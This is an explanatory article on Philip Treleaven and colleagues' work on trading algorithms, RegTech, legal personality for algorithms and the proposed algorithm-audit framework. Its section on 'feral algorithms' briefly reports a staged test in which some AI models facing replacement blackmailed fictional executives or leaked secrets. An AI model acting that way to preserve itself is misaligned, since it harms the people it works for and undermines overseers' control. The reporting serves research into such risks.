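# Philip Treleaven on algorithm auditing, AI assurance and regulation

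## Who is Philip Treleaven, and how did he come to algorithm auditing?

Philip Treleaven (born 1950) is a British computer scientist and professor of computing at University College London (UCL), where he founded the Financial Computing Research Group. He began in computer hardware, then moved to fraud detection and automated trading, and later to software that helps financial firms comply with regulation. Since the late 2010s he has written with colleagues about how the law should treat algorithms and how an outsider could check them. Their main text on such checks is *Towards algorithm auditing* (2024), a survey by Adriano Koshiyama, Emre Kazim, Treleaven and 19 others, first released as a preprint in 2021. Koshiyama and Kazim also founded Holistic AI, a company that audits algorithms.

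The survey defines an algorithm as a finite sequence of well-defined instructions that a computer can carry out. This covers almost any program, but the authors mostly have in mind systems that make or support decisions, such as whom to hire or what to trade. They worry most about machine learning, where developers fit a system to data instead of writing its rules by hand, so the data can also cause errors. The expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, so people checking them mainly had to examine those rules and how the system was built.

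An algorithm audit assesses whether an algorithmic system is legal, ethical and safe against stated criteria. Assurance is the declaration that can follow, stating that the system conforms to a particular standard, practice or regulation. That declaration covers only the criteria used in the audit. Koshiyama and colleagues point out that a system can pass an audit against one code and still break a law that the auditors left out of their framework.

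They compare algorithm auditing to financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a firm's books and gives an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books themselves. They expect governments, business and society to require the same for algorithms, and a new industry to supply it. The comparison is loose, because algorithm auditors do not yet belong to a regulated profession with settled rules, as financial auditors do. Kazim told Eva Behrens, in *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI* (2022), that the analogy is limited because a financial audit usually just records how things stand. His firm also looks for the cause of a problem and proposes a remedy, which he thought closer to a medical diagnosis.

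### From data-flow machines to the stock exchange

Treleaven's doctoral thesis at the University of Manchester was on computer architecture, including data-flow computers. These run each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, rather than in the order the program gives, so many instructions can run at once. In 1982 he co-wrote a survey of such designs and an article on Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers for artificial intelligence. He also advised the project.

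At UCL he turned to finance. In his lecture slides *AI + Emerging Technologies and future Cybercrime*, Treleaven describes 25 years of work on fraud detection and says he built the first system for detecting insider dealing (trading on information the public does not have) for the London Stock Exchange. According to another biographical account, his team built one of the first, which is probably the safer claim. The slides also mention nine start-ups he co-founded, 16 years of developing trading systems with banks and funds, and advisory work for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms.

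The trading systems matter most for his later work on algorithm auditing, because they gave him long experience with programs that handle other people's money quickly and on their own.

### How a trading algorithm works

Yingsaeree, Treleaven and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithmic Trading*, define algorithmic trading as the use of programs to automate one or more stages of trading: analysing data, generating recommendations to buy or sell, and executing the orders. Humans, programs or both together can carry out any of these stages. Treleaven, Michal Galas and Vidhi Lalchand gave a fuller account in *Algorithmic Trading Review* (2013). Algorithmic trading by then made up over 73% of US share volume, according to figures they cite.

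Their worked example is a momentum strategy, a bet that rising or falling shares will keep moving in the same direction. Someone first has to clean errors out of the price data. An "alpha model" then makes the prediction, using a single rule in this example. If a share's price is above its average for the last 60 minutes, the program generates a buy signal, and if it is below, a sell signal. A separate model estimates how much the portfolio could lose. Next the program decides how much of each share to hold. The example splits the money equally, so with $1 million spread over ten shares, a buy signal for Google at $591.93 leads to an order for 168 shares, worth just under $100,000. The program also buys or sells the S&P 500 index so that a move in the whole market has little effect on the portfolio's value. Afterwards it compares the price at the moment of decision with the price it got,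 and moves money away from shares that did badly.

The program also sells everything if the portfolio's value falls below a threshold from the risk model, and then stays off until a person restarts it. Koshiyama and colleagues later list "circuit-breaking" among the ways to make an algorithm robust once it is in use, which looks like much the same idea applied outside finance.

Before trading real money, the developers back-test the strategy by running it on past prices to see how it would have done. The example uses six years of daily data, from July 2005 to July 2011. On the first five years, the developers try every combination of two settings, the length of the averaging window and the time between portfolio adjustments. They score each combination by its Sharpe ratio, essentially the average daily return divided by the standard deviation of those returns, which favors steady gains over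 erratic ones. They then test the strategy on the sixth year, which they had not used to choose the settings. Treleaven and his co-authors value back-testing mainly because it reveals a strategy's vulnerabilities, and they do not claim that a good result predicts future profit.

The procedure has some weaknesses. To get complete data, the authors took a 2007 list of the S&P 500 and kept only the 414 shares with prices for the full six years, then dropped eight more because of abnormal daily jumps. A trader in 2005 could not have known which companies would still be listed in 2011, and this selection leaves out companies that collapsed in the 2008 crisis, which would have hurt the results. The authors also chose the final version partly on its results in the sixth year, so that year is no longer a clean test. These weaknesses hardly matter in a teaching example, but they matter more in auditing,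 because an auditor who reruns a developer's back-test also inherits the developer's choice of data.

### Where it fails: the Flash Crash and Knight Capital

The 2013 review warns that a trading system may have hundreds of variables, and that a minor change to one can have a catastrophic effect on performance. The authors add that researchers know very little about how these systems interact, within a market or even within one firm. They give two examples of costly mistakes.

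In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 9%, which by their figure took $600 billion off the value of the market. In a guest post for the news site Legal Futures, Barnett, Koshiyama and Treleaven add that the fall took 20 minutes. The 9% and $600 billion figures describe the market at its lowest point. Prices recovered quickly, so "wiped", the verb in both texts, suggests a more lasting loss than there was. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported that an algorithmic trade by a mutual fund company had triggered the wave of selling, and that high-frequency trading may have added to the volatility that followed. Neither text dwells on the problem this raises for auditing. If the damage came from many programs reacting to one another, an auditor who examined only one of them might have found little wrong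 with it.

The other case is Knight Capital, a US market-making firm, and the papers' accounts of it need correcting. The 2013 review puts the firm's loss on August 1, 2012 at $440 million and attributes it to the erratic behaviour of the firm's trading algorithms. Barnett and colleagues give the same figure, and say that Knight had deployed "an untested trading algorithm which went rogue" and destroyed the company in 30 minutes. The 2021 preprint of *Towards Algorithm Auditing* refers instead to "Knight Capital's bankruptcy (~$450M)".

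Investors rescued Knight within days with about $400 million, so it did not go bankrupt, and in 2013 it merged with Getco, another trading firm. The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight put the loss at more than $460 million and the episode at about 45 minutes, so the survey's figures are slightly low. The larger difference is over the cause. According to the SEC, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code still on that server sent out millions of unintended orders. Knight lacked ordinary controls over installing software and stopping a runaway program; the problem was not something a trading model had learned. The episode still supports the case for audits, but more mundane ones than the phrase "rogue algorithm" suggests, which check the installation procedure and the off switch as well as the mathematics. The abstract of the survey's 2024 version no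 longer mentions Knight. It now cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay and a photo-labelling failure at Google alongside Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool.

### RegTech: automating the regulator's side

A regulator who reads quarterly reports will always be late if trading runs at machine speed. RegTech is meant to address roughly this problem. *FinTech, RegTech and the Reconceptualization of Financial Regulation* (Arner, Barberis and Buckley, 2017) defines RegTech as the use of technology, particularly information technology, for regulatory monitoring, reporting and compliance.

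In *Financial regulation of FinTech*, Treleaven (2015) proposed an open-source software platform for regulating financial technology firms, an international standards body for the whole field, and a "regulatory XML". XML is a text format that labels each piece of data so that any program can read it, and a regulatory version would let firms report in one common form. A regulator could then analyse every firm's reports together, automatically and online. He also expected new "RegTech" companies to sell the compliance software. Six years later, his forecast of an auditing industry followed the same pattern, in which a new duty to comply creates a market for tools that show compliance.

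Some biographical accounts credit Treleaven with introducing the word RegTech. He used it early, in the 2015 article, but the UK Treasury also used it in its March 2015 budget document, and the FCA asked the industry for its views on the subject that November. Treleaven was advising regulators, so he may have introduced the word to officials, but these documents do not show that he did.

He also worked with the FCA on sandboxes and tech sprints. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which firms can test new products or software before general release. This is somewhat like back-testing a trading strategy, except that the regulator can observe the test. *FinTech and RegTech in a Nutshell, and the Future in a Sandbox* presents sandboxes as a way to help regulators promote both innovation and market confidence. Treleaven describes tech sprints as "essentially hackathons", events at which programmers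 and other interested people work on new tools.

Publications link Treleaven's work on financial compliance to algorithm auditing. Koshiyama and colleagues say the auditing industry they foresee will need "RegTech-inspired solutions and business models", and they cite a 2017 article by Treleaven and Bogdan Batrinca on automating financial compliance. Between those two publications, Treleaven, Koshiyama and the barrister Jeremy Barnett extended the subject beyond finance in "Algorithms: Law and Regulation" (2019).

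### Koshiyama, Kazim and Holistic AI

Koshiyama was a doctoral student in UCL's computer science department, on a Brazilian government scholarship, when he began publishing with Treleaven. Kazim came from philosophy. He and Koshiyama met at UCL in 2018, according to the International Curators Forum's profile *Emre Kazim*. Kazim told Behrens that he had written about digital ethics and ended up among the computer scientists "by accident". He was following the policy debate, while Koshiyama was working out how to test algorithms technically. The department's engineers were asking how they could show that an algorithm deserved trust, because the public was worried about Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data and about software that predicts reoffending.

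In Leavy's interview *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, Kazim says that the company Holistic AI came at least two years after his first work on digital ethics. He told Behrens that Koshiyama and his co-authors had developed the audit framework, piloted it, and "spun the company out" once they had seen it work in practice.

Treleaven's documented role in this is as a senior colleague. He co-wrote the framework, and he and Koshiyama shared a research grant from Cisco, the networking company, according to the Goldsmiths repository's record of the 2024 paper. Kazim names himself and Koshiyama as the founders of Holistic AI. Treleaven does not name his nine start-ups in his slides, so the slides are not evidence that Holistic AI is one of them.

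Kazim said in 2022 that the company sold an assessment in stages, along with software for auditing and managing the risks of AI. The auditors ask where a system is used and who is responsible for it, decide which risks are relevant, and test for those. A hiring system needs a check for bias, but Kazim saw no point in one for a trading algorithm, which he would test for robustness and performance. This difference suggests how far the project had moved from Treleaven's starting point. Fairness between groups of people now takes up much of the audit literature but hardly comes up in the trading papers.

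People who forecast the growth of algorithm auditing, and expected the law to make it compulsory, went on to found a firm that sells it. They did not hide the connection, since the 2024 paper lists Holistic AI among its authors' affiliations, and the company's website offers *Towards Algorithm Auditing* for download next to a button for booking a demonstration. But the forecast of "exponential growth" in algorithm auditing is best read as coming partly from the sellers.

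Another difficulty with the firm's method is that the auditor partly judges its own advice. Under the procedure Kazim described, the same company finds the fault, recommends a fix and, once the client has applied it, declares the system assured. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for auditors "free from conflicts of interest".

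## What new law did Treleaven and his co-authors propose for algorithms?

Before they wrote about audits, Treleaven, Barnett and Koshiyama argued that algorithms need a place in the law. They made the case to computer scientists in "Algorithms: Law and Regulation" (2019) and to lawyers in a guest post for Legal Futures. In the post, Barnett and colleagues wrote that intelligent algorithms will increasingly need formal training, testing, verification, certification, regulation, insurance and a status in law. Most of these extend what engineers, insurers and regulators already do, but the status in law would be new. It would give a program legal personality, letting it hold rights and duties as people and companies can. They said they wanted to start a discussion, and the post contains no draft rules.

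### Testing and certification

A payroll program has a right answer for every payslip, so a tester can check its output against that answer. Barnett and colleagues say AI algorithms are different because they adapt, learn and influence their environment without being explicitly programmed to. They don't explain in detail why this makes testing so hard, but a few examples show why. Nobody has a full list of right answers for a system that learned to judge loan applications, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. If the system keeps learning after release, customers soon use a version that no tester has seen. A trading program that buys heavily changes the price it is trying to predict.

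Treleaven and his co-authors name two kinds of test. One is formal verification, which means proving or disproving mathematically that an algorithm is correct with respect to an exact specification. The developers of the momentum strategy described earlier could try to prove that the program never orders more than $100,000 of any one share, whatever prices come in. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those nobody thought to try, but it doesn't show whether the limit is sensible or the strategy is good. Formal verification also requires a property that someone can state exactly, so developers can't verify that an algorithm "treats applicants fairly" until someone has chosen a definition of fairness.

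Cross-validation estimates performance from data instead. In the usual version, developers split their records into k equal parts, fit the system to all but one, and measure its error on the part left out. They do this for each part in turn and average the errors: (E₁ + … + Eₖ) / k. With 1,000 past loans and k = 5, they fit the system five times, each time on 800 loans, and test it on the other 200.

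The guest post describes cross-validation as a way to assess how an algorithm performs in practice, which overstates what the method can show. All 1,000 loans come from the same old records, so the system can score well five times and still fail if a recession changes who repays. With share prices, shuffling the data also lets the program learn from days later than the ones it has to predict. The 2013 trading example avoided this by holding back the last year of data.

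In the authors' scheme, certification ensures that an algorithm conforms to one or more standards from ISO (the international standards organisation), the engineers' association IEEE or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A customer or insurer could then rely on the certificate instead of repeating the tests. Unlike the other two bodies, the FDA is a regulator and can keep a medical product off the market. Because a certificate describes a fixed product and learning software changes, the FDA began, some years after the guest post, to let makers of medical software seek approval in advance for a described range of updates.

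### A regulator for algorithms

Barnett and colleagues also ask whether to create a new regulator modelled on the Health and Safety Executive, the British body that inspects workplaces and prosecutes employers, but they do not settle the question. A code of sanctions would support the regulator, and they suggest borrowing from the European rules that keep unsafe goods off the market. Some sectors already had their own rules. Barnett and colleagues note that high-frequency traders, for example, must keep their records and algorithms for at least five years.

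Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, developed a similar idea in much more detail. His 2019 lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, urged lawyers and judges to start thinking about problems that were arriving very fast. The published version, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), proposes an expert commission of programmers, assisted by lawyers and ethicists. It would read commercially sensitive code in confidence, hear from interested groups, and publish as much as it could. Courts could send it code for a neutral opinion instead of listening to rival experts. Sales doubted that government departments could check code themselves, since they often buy in systems precisely because they lack the skills.

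He acknowledged that the commission would be expensive, would struggle to find the algorithms worth examining among so many, and would amount to one expert elite watching another. One advantage it has over the private auditing industry that Treleaven's group later forecast is that companies would not choose and pay their own examiners.

### Should an algorithm be a legal person?

The argument for legal personality starts from companies, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued without being human. Algorithms now do business with people, companies and one another, so Treleaven and his co-authors reason that algorithms need legal status too.

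The starting point is correct, but it only shows that the law can create artificial persons. Companies get this status on conditions. They have to register, they can hold money to pay what they owe, and people run them. Barnett and colleagues go further by writing that algorithms "are rapidly emerging as artificial persons", which was wrong as a statement of law and still is. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, states that AI systems have no separate legal personality and that nobody can sue or prosecute them.

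The middle step, that algorithms do business, is true in the sense that a ticket machine sells tickets, but the machine's owner is the seller. The authors' conclusion also requires that courts cannot satisfactorily trace a program's actions to a person or company behind it, and their own legal examples don't establish this.

One is a "recent" decision that, by their account, denied software the power to make contracts for an insurer. They don't name the case, but it is probably *Software Solutions Partners*, a 2007 High Court tax case in which the judge said that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law. But he also accepted that the software could automatically conclude insurance contracts that bound the insurers, who had agreed to this beforehand. So the contracts were valid without the program needing any legal status of its own.

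The example about company directors is more muddled. Treleaven and his co-authors write that section 156A of the "Companies Act 1986" will be amended so that only natural persons (human beings) can be directors. They say this followed press reports of a venture capital firm that gave an algorithm a vote on investments. Section 156A is in the Companies Act 2006, and Britain has no Companies Act 1986. Parliament added the section in 2015, and ministers had not yet brought it into force when Treleaven and his co-authors were writing. Parliament aimed it at companies that serve as directors of other companies, which can hide who is in control. The 2006 Act already required every company to have at least one human director.

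They also write that robo-advisers, programs that give investment advice, are registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission but are not fiduciaries, meaning they have no legal duty to put the client first. But the Commission's 2017 guidance states that registered robo-advisers owe the same fiduciary duties as other registered advisers. The duty falls on the firm that runs the program, as an opponent of legal personality for algorithms would want.

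The best test of this approach so far may be a case from Singapore, *B2C2 v Quoine*, which *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* discusses. A glitch between a currency trader's program and a trading platform's program led to automatic purchases at about 1/250th of the currency's true value. The platform wanted to undo the trades but lost in court. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the judge looked at what the programmers had known and expected, though they had taken no part in the trades, and a majority of the Court of Appeal did the same. Sales thought that this would seem "completely illogical" once programs operate independently enough. He suggested that contract law should then rely less on consent and more on whether an exchange was fair.

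#### Where nobody may be liable

Harm is a harder problem than contracts. The Law Commission worries about "liability gaps", cases where an autonomous system does damage and no person is liable. Its example is a household robot that has passed an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can work out. The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen the injury. That argument would probably fail, because under English negligence law only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and it is obvious that a machine sharing a room with a baby might hurt it. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they may have breached no duty, and then no one is liable. The Commission adds that this is not always a defect, since people already cause harm for which no one is liable, and that the question is whether a particular gap is acceptable.

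In the Commission's more troubling example, from criminal law, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements persuade more of them. No employee reads the messages. The offence requires someone to have made false statements knowingly or recklessly, and perhaps nobody at the company did.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that publishes legal statements on new technology, has since concluded that English law can largely handle AI harm without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement covers only non-deliberate harm under private law, according to the summary by Lavy, Munden and colleagues in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, so it does not resolve the investor example. Legal personality would not obviously resolve it either,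 since a court would still have to decide what it means for a program to know that a statement is false.

The Law Commission has not ruled out legal personality for AI. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports its arguments for and against. Personality might fill liability gaps and encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. But that separation could also turn AI systems into "liability shields" for the people who profit from them, and suing a system would be worthwhile only if it had its own funds. Compulsory insurance compensates victims more directly. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 uses it for self-driving cars, without making the car a legal person. Chesterman (2026) likewise argues that existing frameworks can deal with short-term gaps in accountability, though he thinks superintelligence might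 eventually require us to reconsider.

### Companies with no human controller

An algorithm might get most of the benefits of legal personality without any new law. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) builds on the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's demonstration that anyone can put a program in control of a US limited liability company. The company is the legal person, but the program exercises the company's rights, including owning property and making contracts. The program could then set up more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

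LoPucki expects such entities to be most successful in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can escape one jurisdiction's rules by moving to another. States that compete for registration fees have little reason to tighten their rules. Barnett and colleagues hoped that legal status would help bring algorithms under control, but LoPucki thinks it gives them an identity to hide behind.

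The legal half of this argument is stronger than the technical half. In 2018 the evidence that programs could run profitable businesses was mostly their victories at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus commentators' opinions. Today's AI agents make the prospect less remote. British law offers some protection by requiring a human director, though a director who simply obeys the program would formally meet that requirement.

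### Criminal and feral algorithms

Treleaven, Barnett and others warned of a "cybercrime tsunami" in a 2023 paper, "The Future of Cybercrime". In his slides from June that year, Treleaven divides the subject into CrimeTech (criminals' innovations), InfoSec (technology that protects information) and LawTech (technology for law enforcement). According to St Pauls Chambers' *The Future of Cybercrime*, Barnett wanted a further category, JudicialTech, to prompt debate about whether judges and the parties to a dispute need different rules for using AI.

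The slides list algorithms among the "new actors" in crime. A criminal algorithm is one that somebody deliberately creates to commit crimes. A feral algorithm becomes criminal unintentionally, and may corrupt or conspire with superintelligent systems. Treleaven doesn't distinguish the two consistently, since another slide counts algorithms that evolve to commit crimes as criminal ones. The difference matters in law because police can look for the human offender who deliberately created a criminal algorithm, but there may be nobody with a guilty mind behind a feral one.

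Feral algorithms sounded like science fiction in 2023, and the slides give no example of one. There is now some experimental evidence for a milder version of the idea. The Law Commission describes a test in which a developer placed 16 advanced models in a fictional business and told them that the business would replace them or change its goals. Some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets, even after being told not to. The test was staged and involved no conspiracy between superintelligent systems, but it showed harmful conduct that nobody had asked for.

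### How the forecast has fared

Treleaven expected deepfakes to spread, the dark web to expand greatly, and criminals to use generative AI for programming. The bullet points include no dates or amounts, so a reader can only check whether events have moved in that direction.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied what criminals discuss, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. They found little disruption from AI so far. Criminals were adopting it mainly in areas they had already automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some romance scams. Skilled programmers used chatbots for routine coding, but beginners got little from them because ready-made scripts were easier.

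Their explanation is economic. Most cybercrime already runs on old, shared tools, and much of the difficulty lies in dull work that better code doesn't help much with, such as managing customers and getting the money out. They also found encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream AI products were having an effect.

This is evidence against a tsunami by early 2026, at least in the part of the criminal world they studied. They left out organised crime groups and states, whose growing collaboration with cybercriminals is one of Treleaven's main worries, and AI coding tools have improved a good deal since. Other work gives more cause for alarm. *AI and Serious Online Crime* also describes criminal use as being at an early stage, but reports widespread evidence that it is accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, phishing and romance scams. In *AI crime*, Maras (2026)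 describes malware that adapts to evade detection. The paper also describes new variants in 2025 of "dark AI", cracked models for criminal use whose abilities had seemed limited in 2023. These accounts agree most closely on fraud.

### Faster laws, earlier warnings

Treleaven makes eight recommendations. One is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new threats. This is reasonable, but its value depends on which sources are scanned. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Another recommendation, self-reporting of emerging criminal trends by AI developers, has the same problem. AI companies already publish reports of misuse, but generally without the data outsiders would need to check them.

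In the slides, Treleaven also looks forward to predictive policing that detains people "before they have the opportunity to commit a crime". He offers no safeguard for people the system wrongly flags, a serious omission given that he elsewhere wants algorithms tested for fairness.

The most distinctive proposal is "rapid-start laws", legal provisions that justice ministries would prepare to allow a quick response to new kinds of cybercrime. Treleaven's model is financial regulators, who can change their rules without waiting for a new Act of Parliament. Criminal offences need more care than regulators' rules, because people can be imprisoned for them and must be able to know about them beforehand.

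There is some evidence that new law is needed. Marotta and Madnick (2025), in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, compared the new United Nations convention with over 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025 and found critical gaps. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, notes that the convention's scope is still in dispute. But many AI-assisted crimes need no new offence. England's Fraud Act 2006, for example, covers dishonest false statements made with any tool, including those made to a machine. Sexual deepfakes did need new offences. They began to circulate widely in 2017, but Parliament outlawed sharing them only in 2023 and creating them in 2025.

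## How does the proposed algorithm audit work?

The 2021 preprint of *Towards Algorithm Auditing*, by Koshiyama and colleagues, had 20 authors. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven then published an eleven-page article, *Algorithm Auditing* (2022), in the IEEE magazine *Computer*. The full survey came out in *Royal Society Open Science* in May 2024, with 22 authors. By then, New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act required audits of some algorithms.

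The framework has four parts. If a company wants software to shortlist job applicants, its engineers build the system and document their work during development. Assessment means testing the system, mitigation means fixing the problems found, and assurance is the final declaration of conformity. The order is not strict, because many fixes require the engineers to retrain the system, which then needs testing again.

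Koshiyama and colleagues divide development into five stages, from preparing the data to putting the system into service, and give each stage a check for each kind of risk. For fairness, the auditor of the hiring system would first ask whether the old applications include enough people from each group, and then whether a variable such as the applicant's neighbourhood stands in for race. While choosing a model, the engineers can build in a limit on unequal treatment. Someone then measures the remaining bias and keeps measuring it once real applicants arrive.

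The authors sort the remedies for bias in a similar way. Before training, engineers can reweight the old applications or add more from minority groups. During training, they can penalise the model for treating groups differently. After training, they can change the model's decisions without changing the model. One such method, reject option classification, decides borderline cases in favour of the disadvantaged group. An American employer should be very careful with it, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting the scores or cut-offs of employment tests by race or sex. The authors' table of remedies is purely technical, so a lawyer needs to review it before engineers use it.

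### What the auditor tests for

The survey covers four kinds of risk, called verticals: robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy. In their summary for the OECD's AI policy site, Koshiyama and colleagues list five, because they separate efficacy (how well a system does its job) from robustness. The survey includes accuracy under robustness, so the fifth vertical is mostly a new label for something it already covers.

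It is a useful relabelling, though, because the two need different tests. Write x for what the system knows about a case, f(x) for its prediction, y for the right answer and L for the penalty for a wrong one. To find out how well the system works, the auditor averages the penalty over validation cases:

Expected loss ≈ mean of L(y, f(x))

To find out how it copes with interference, the auditor alters each case by a small amount δ, within agreed limits, and keeps the worst result:

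Adversarial risk ≈ mean of [the largest L(y, f(x + δ)) for any allowed δ]

A hiring system could do well on the first and badly on the second if applicants can move up the ranking by rewording a CV without changing its facts. The formula does not specify which changes to a CV count as small, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

The auditor tests privacy by trying to attack the system. One attack tries to work out from the system's answers whether a particular person was in the training data, and another tries to build a near copy of the system by querying it repeatedly. The privacy audit also involves paperwork, mainly a data protection impact assessment.

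As for explainability, some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, engineers add explanations afterwards. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case, while SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Both are approximations, so an explanation can be clear and still misdescribe what the system did. The proposed audit therefore also tests whether explanations are accurate and stable.

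### Fairness in numbers

Fairness has several measures, and they can disagree. Here is an invented hiring system with two groups of applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 50 | 18 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 2 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified selected) | 50% | 45% |
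| False positive rate (share of the unqualified selected) | 10% | 3.3% |

The statistical parity difference is the gap between the selection rates, 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67. Koshiyama and colleagues appear to define the statistical parity difference with a division too, but in one of their examples they set its acceptable range at −0.1 to 0.1. That range only makes sense for a difference, since equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

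The hiring system narrowly passes by that range but fails by the impact ratio, at least under the old rule of thumb among US regulators that a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The sample is also so small that, if the system selected from both groups at the same rate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in fifteen tries.

The average odds difference takes qualifications into account. It is the mean of the two groups' gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate:

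½ [(0.100 − 0.033) + (0.50 − 0.45)] ≈ 0.058

This is smaller than the parity difference because Group B has a lower share of qualified applicants. If the system had selected Group B's qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rates as Group A's, it would have selected half of the 40 qualified applicants and a tenth of the 60 unqualified ones, or 26 people. So 4 of the 10 percentage points in the parity difference come from the mix of applicants, and the other 6 come from different treatment.

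The same arithmetic shows why, as the authors note, no system can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates differ by (0.5 − 0.4) × (TPR − FPR). This gap disappears only if the TPR equals the FPR, which would mean that the system selects unqualified applicants at the same rate as qualified ones.

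The average odds difference has its own weakness, because opposite errors cancel out. Suppose the system had selected 9 of Group B's 60 unqualified applicants instead of 2. The false positive gap would then be −0.05 and the true positive gap would still be 0.05, so the measure would be zero, even though the system had become worse at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones in Group B.

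It also depends on knowing who was qualified. An employer usually learns this only about the people it hires. For everyone else, "qualified" may just record an earlier recruiter's opinion, including any prejudice behind it.

### Trade-offs

Improving a system on one vertical can make it worse on another. Koshiyama and colleagues illustrate this with a chart in which each dot is one possible configuration of a system. They require a statistical parity difference between −0.1 and 0.1 and an accuracy of at least 0.53, and only three configurations meet both conditions. These limits are illustrative, since an accuracy of 0.53 would be barely better than tossing a coin if the two answers were equally common. They suggest setting such limits by consulting the business, the end users, standards, regulations and best practice. The end users of a hiring system are recruiters, so rejected applicants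 can influence the limits only through the law.

Privacy and fairness conflict more directly. A company that never records its applicants' race protects their privacy, but its auditor cannot compare racial groups. Leaving out group membership does not remove the bias either. In the paper's example, a mortgage system did not use the applicant's sex, but income and loan size still affected its decisions about women much more than those about men.

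Not every pair of verticals conflicts, though. In another example, the authors drop the variables that contribute little to the predictions, reducing the number from 20 to 8. The system then uses less personal data and is easier to explain. They also doubt the familiar claim that simple models are easier to explain but less accurate, because a linear model can be the most accurate available and still be hard to explain if engineers have heavily transformed its inputs.

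### Seven levels of access

How much of this an auditor can test depends on how much access the company gives. Researchers usually distinguish "black-box" access, where the auditor can only query the system, from "white-box" access, where the auditor can see everything. Treleaven and his co-authors add five more levels around and between these two.

| Level | What the auditor has | Tests this makes possible | Typical use | Suggested oversight |
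|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists and documents, no access to the system | Review of how the company built it | Sales forecasting | Guidelines |
| 2. Model ("black-box") | Queries with made-up inputs | Adversarial attacks, which variables matter | Cyber security | External audit or certification |
| 3. Input | Queries with the real training inputs | Gaps in selection rates, leaks about who was in the data | Recruitment | External audit |
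| 4. Outcome | The true outcomes as well | Accuracy, gaps in error rates, drift over time | Credit scoring | External audit |
| 5. Parameter control | The ability to recalibrate the model | Stability of decisions and explanations | Facial recognition | External audit |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective the model was trained on | Retraining, stress tests, the price of reducing bias | Algorithmic trading | Internal or external audit |
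| 7. "White-box" | Everything | Review of the choice of model and its development | Self-driving vehicles | Internal audit |

In the hiring example, an auditor can calculate the parity difference and the impact ratio from just the system's decisions and each applicant's group, so Level 3 is enough if the data record the group. To calculate the average odds difference, the auditor also needs the true outcomes, which are available only from Level 4.

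The authors' choice of Level 3 for recruitment is therefore awkward. An auditor at that level could report that Group B's selection rate is two-thirds of Group A's, but could not tell how much of the gap comes from qualifications, which the employer would probably raise first in its defence. The authors also put Local Law 144 at Level 4, although comparing selection rates requires only Level 3 in their scheme. The confusion may come from their use of "outcome" for both the system's decision and what turned out to be true.

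At Level 5, the auditor can adjust a model's parameters without knowing what type of model it is. The authors think a software interface could provide this access fairly easily, but the company would have to build one that lets the auditor control the parameters without revealing the type of model.

The seven levels soon reappeared in Akula and Garibay's *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021), in the same order and similar words. That paper calls them "phases", which wrongly suggests that an auditor works through them in sequence. Its reference list omits the preprint but includes a paper on insurance that Treleaven and Koshiyama co-wrote. The match is too close for Akula and Garibay's paper to count as independent support for the scheme.

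#### Is black-box access enough?

Koshiyama and colleagues began their 2021 abstract with Volkswagen's "Dieselgate", a case that shows the limits of testing from outside. The cars' software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and cut emissions only then. An inspector who ran only the standard test would have passed the car, but might have found the trick with access to the code.

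*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors with access to a model's internal values can attack it more effectively, study how it arrives at its answers, and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, code and the developer's own test results. A single scale doesn't capture this well, because the seven levels put documents at the bottom, as the least a company can offer, but a memo about a failed internal test may be more useful to an auditor than several levels of access to the model.

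#### Who should get full access?

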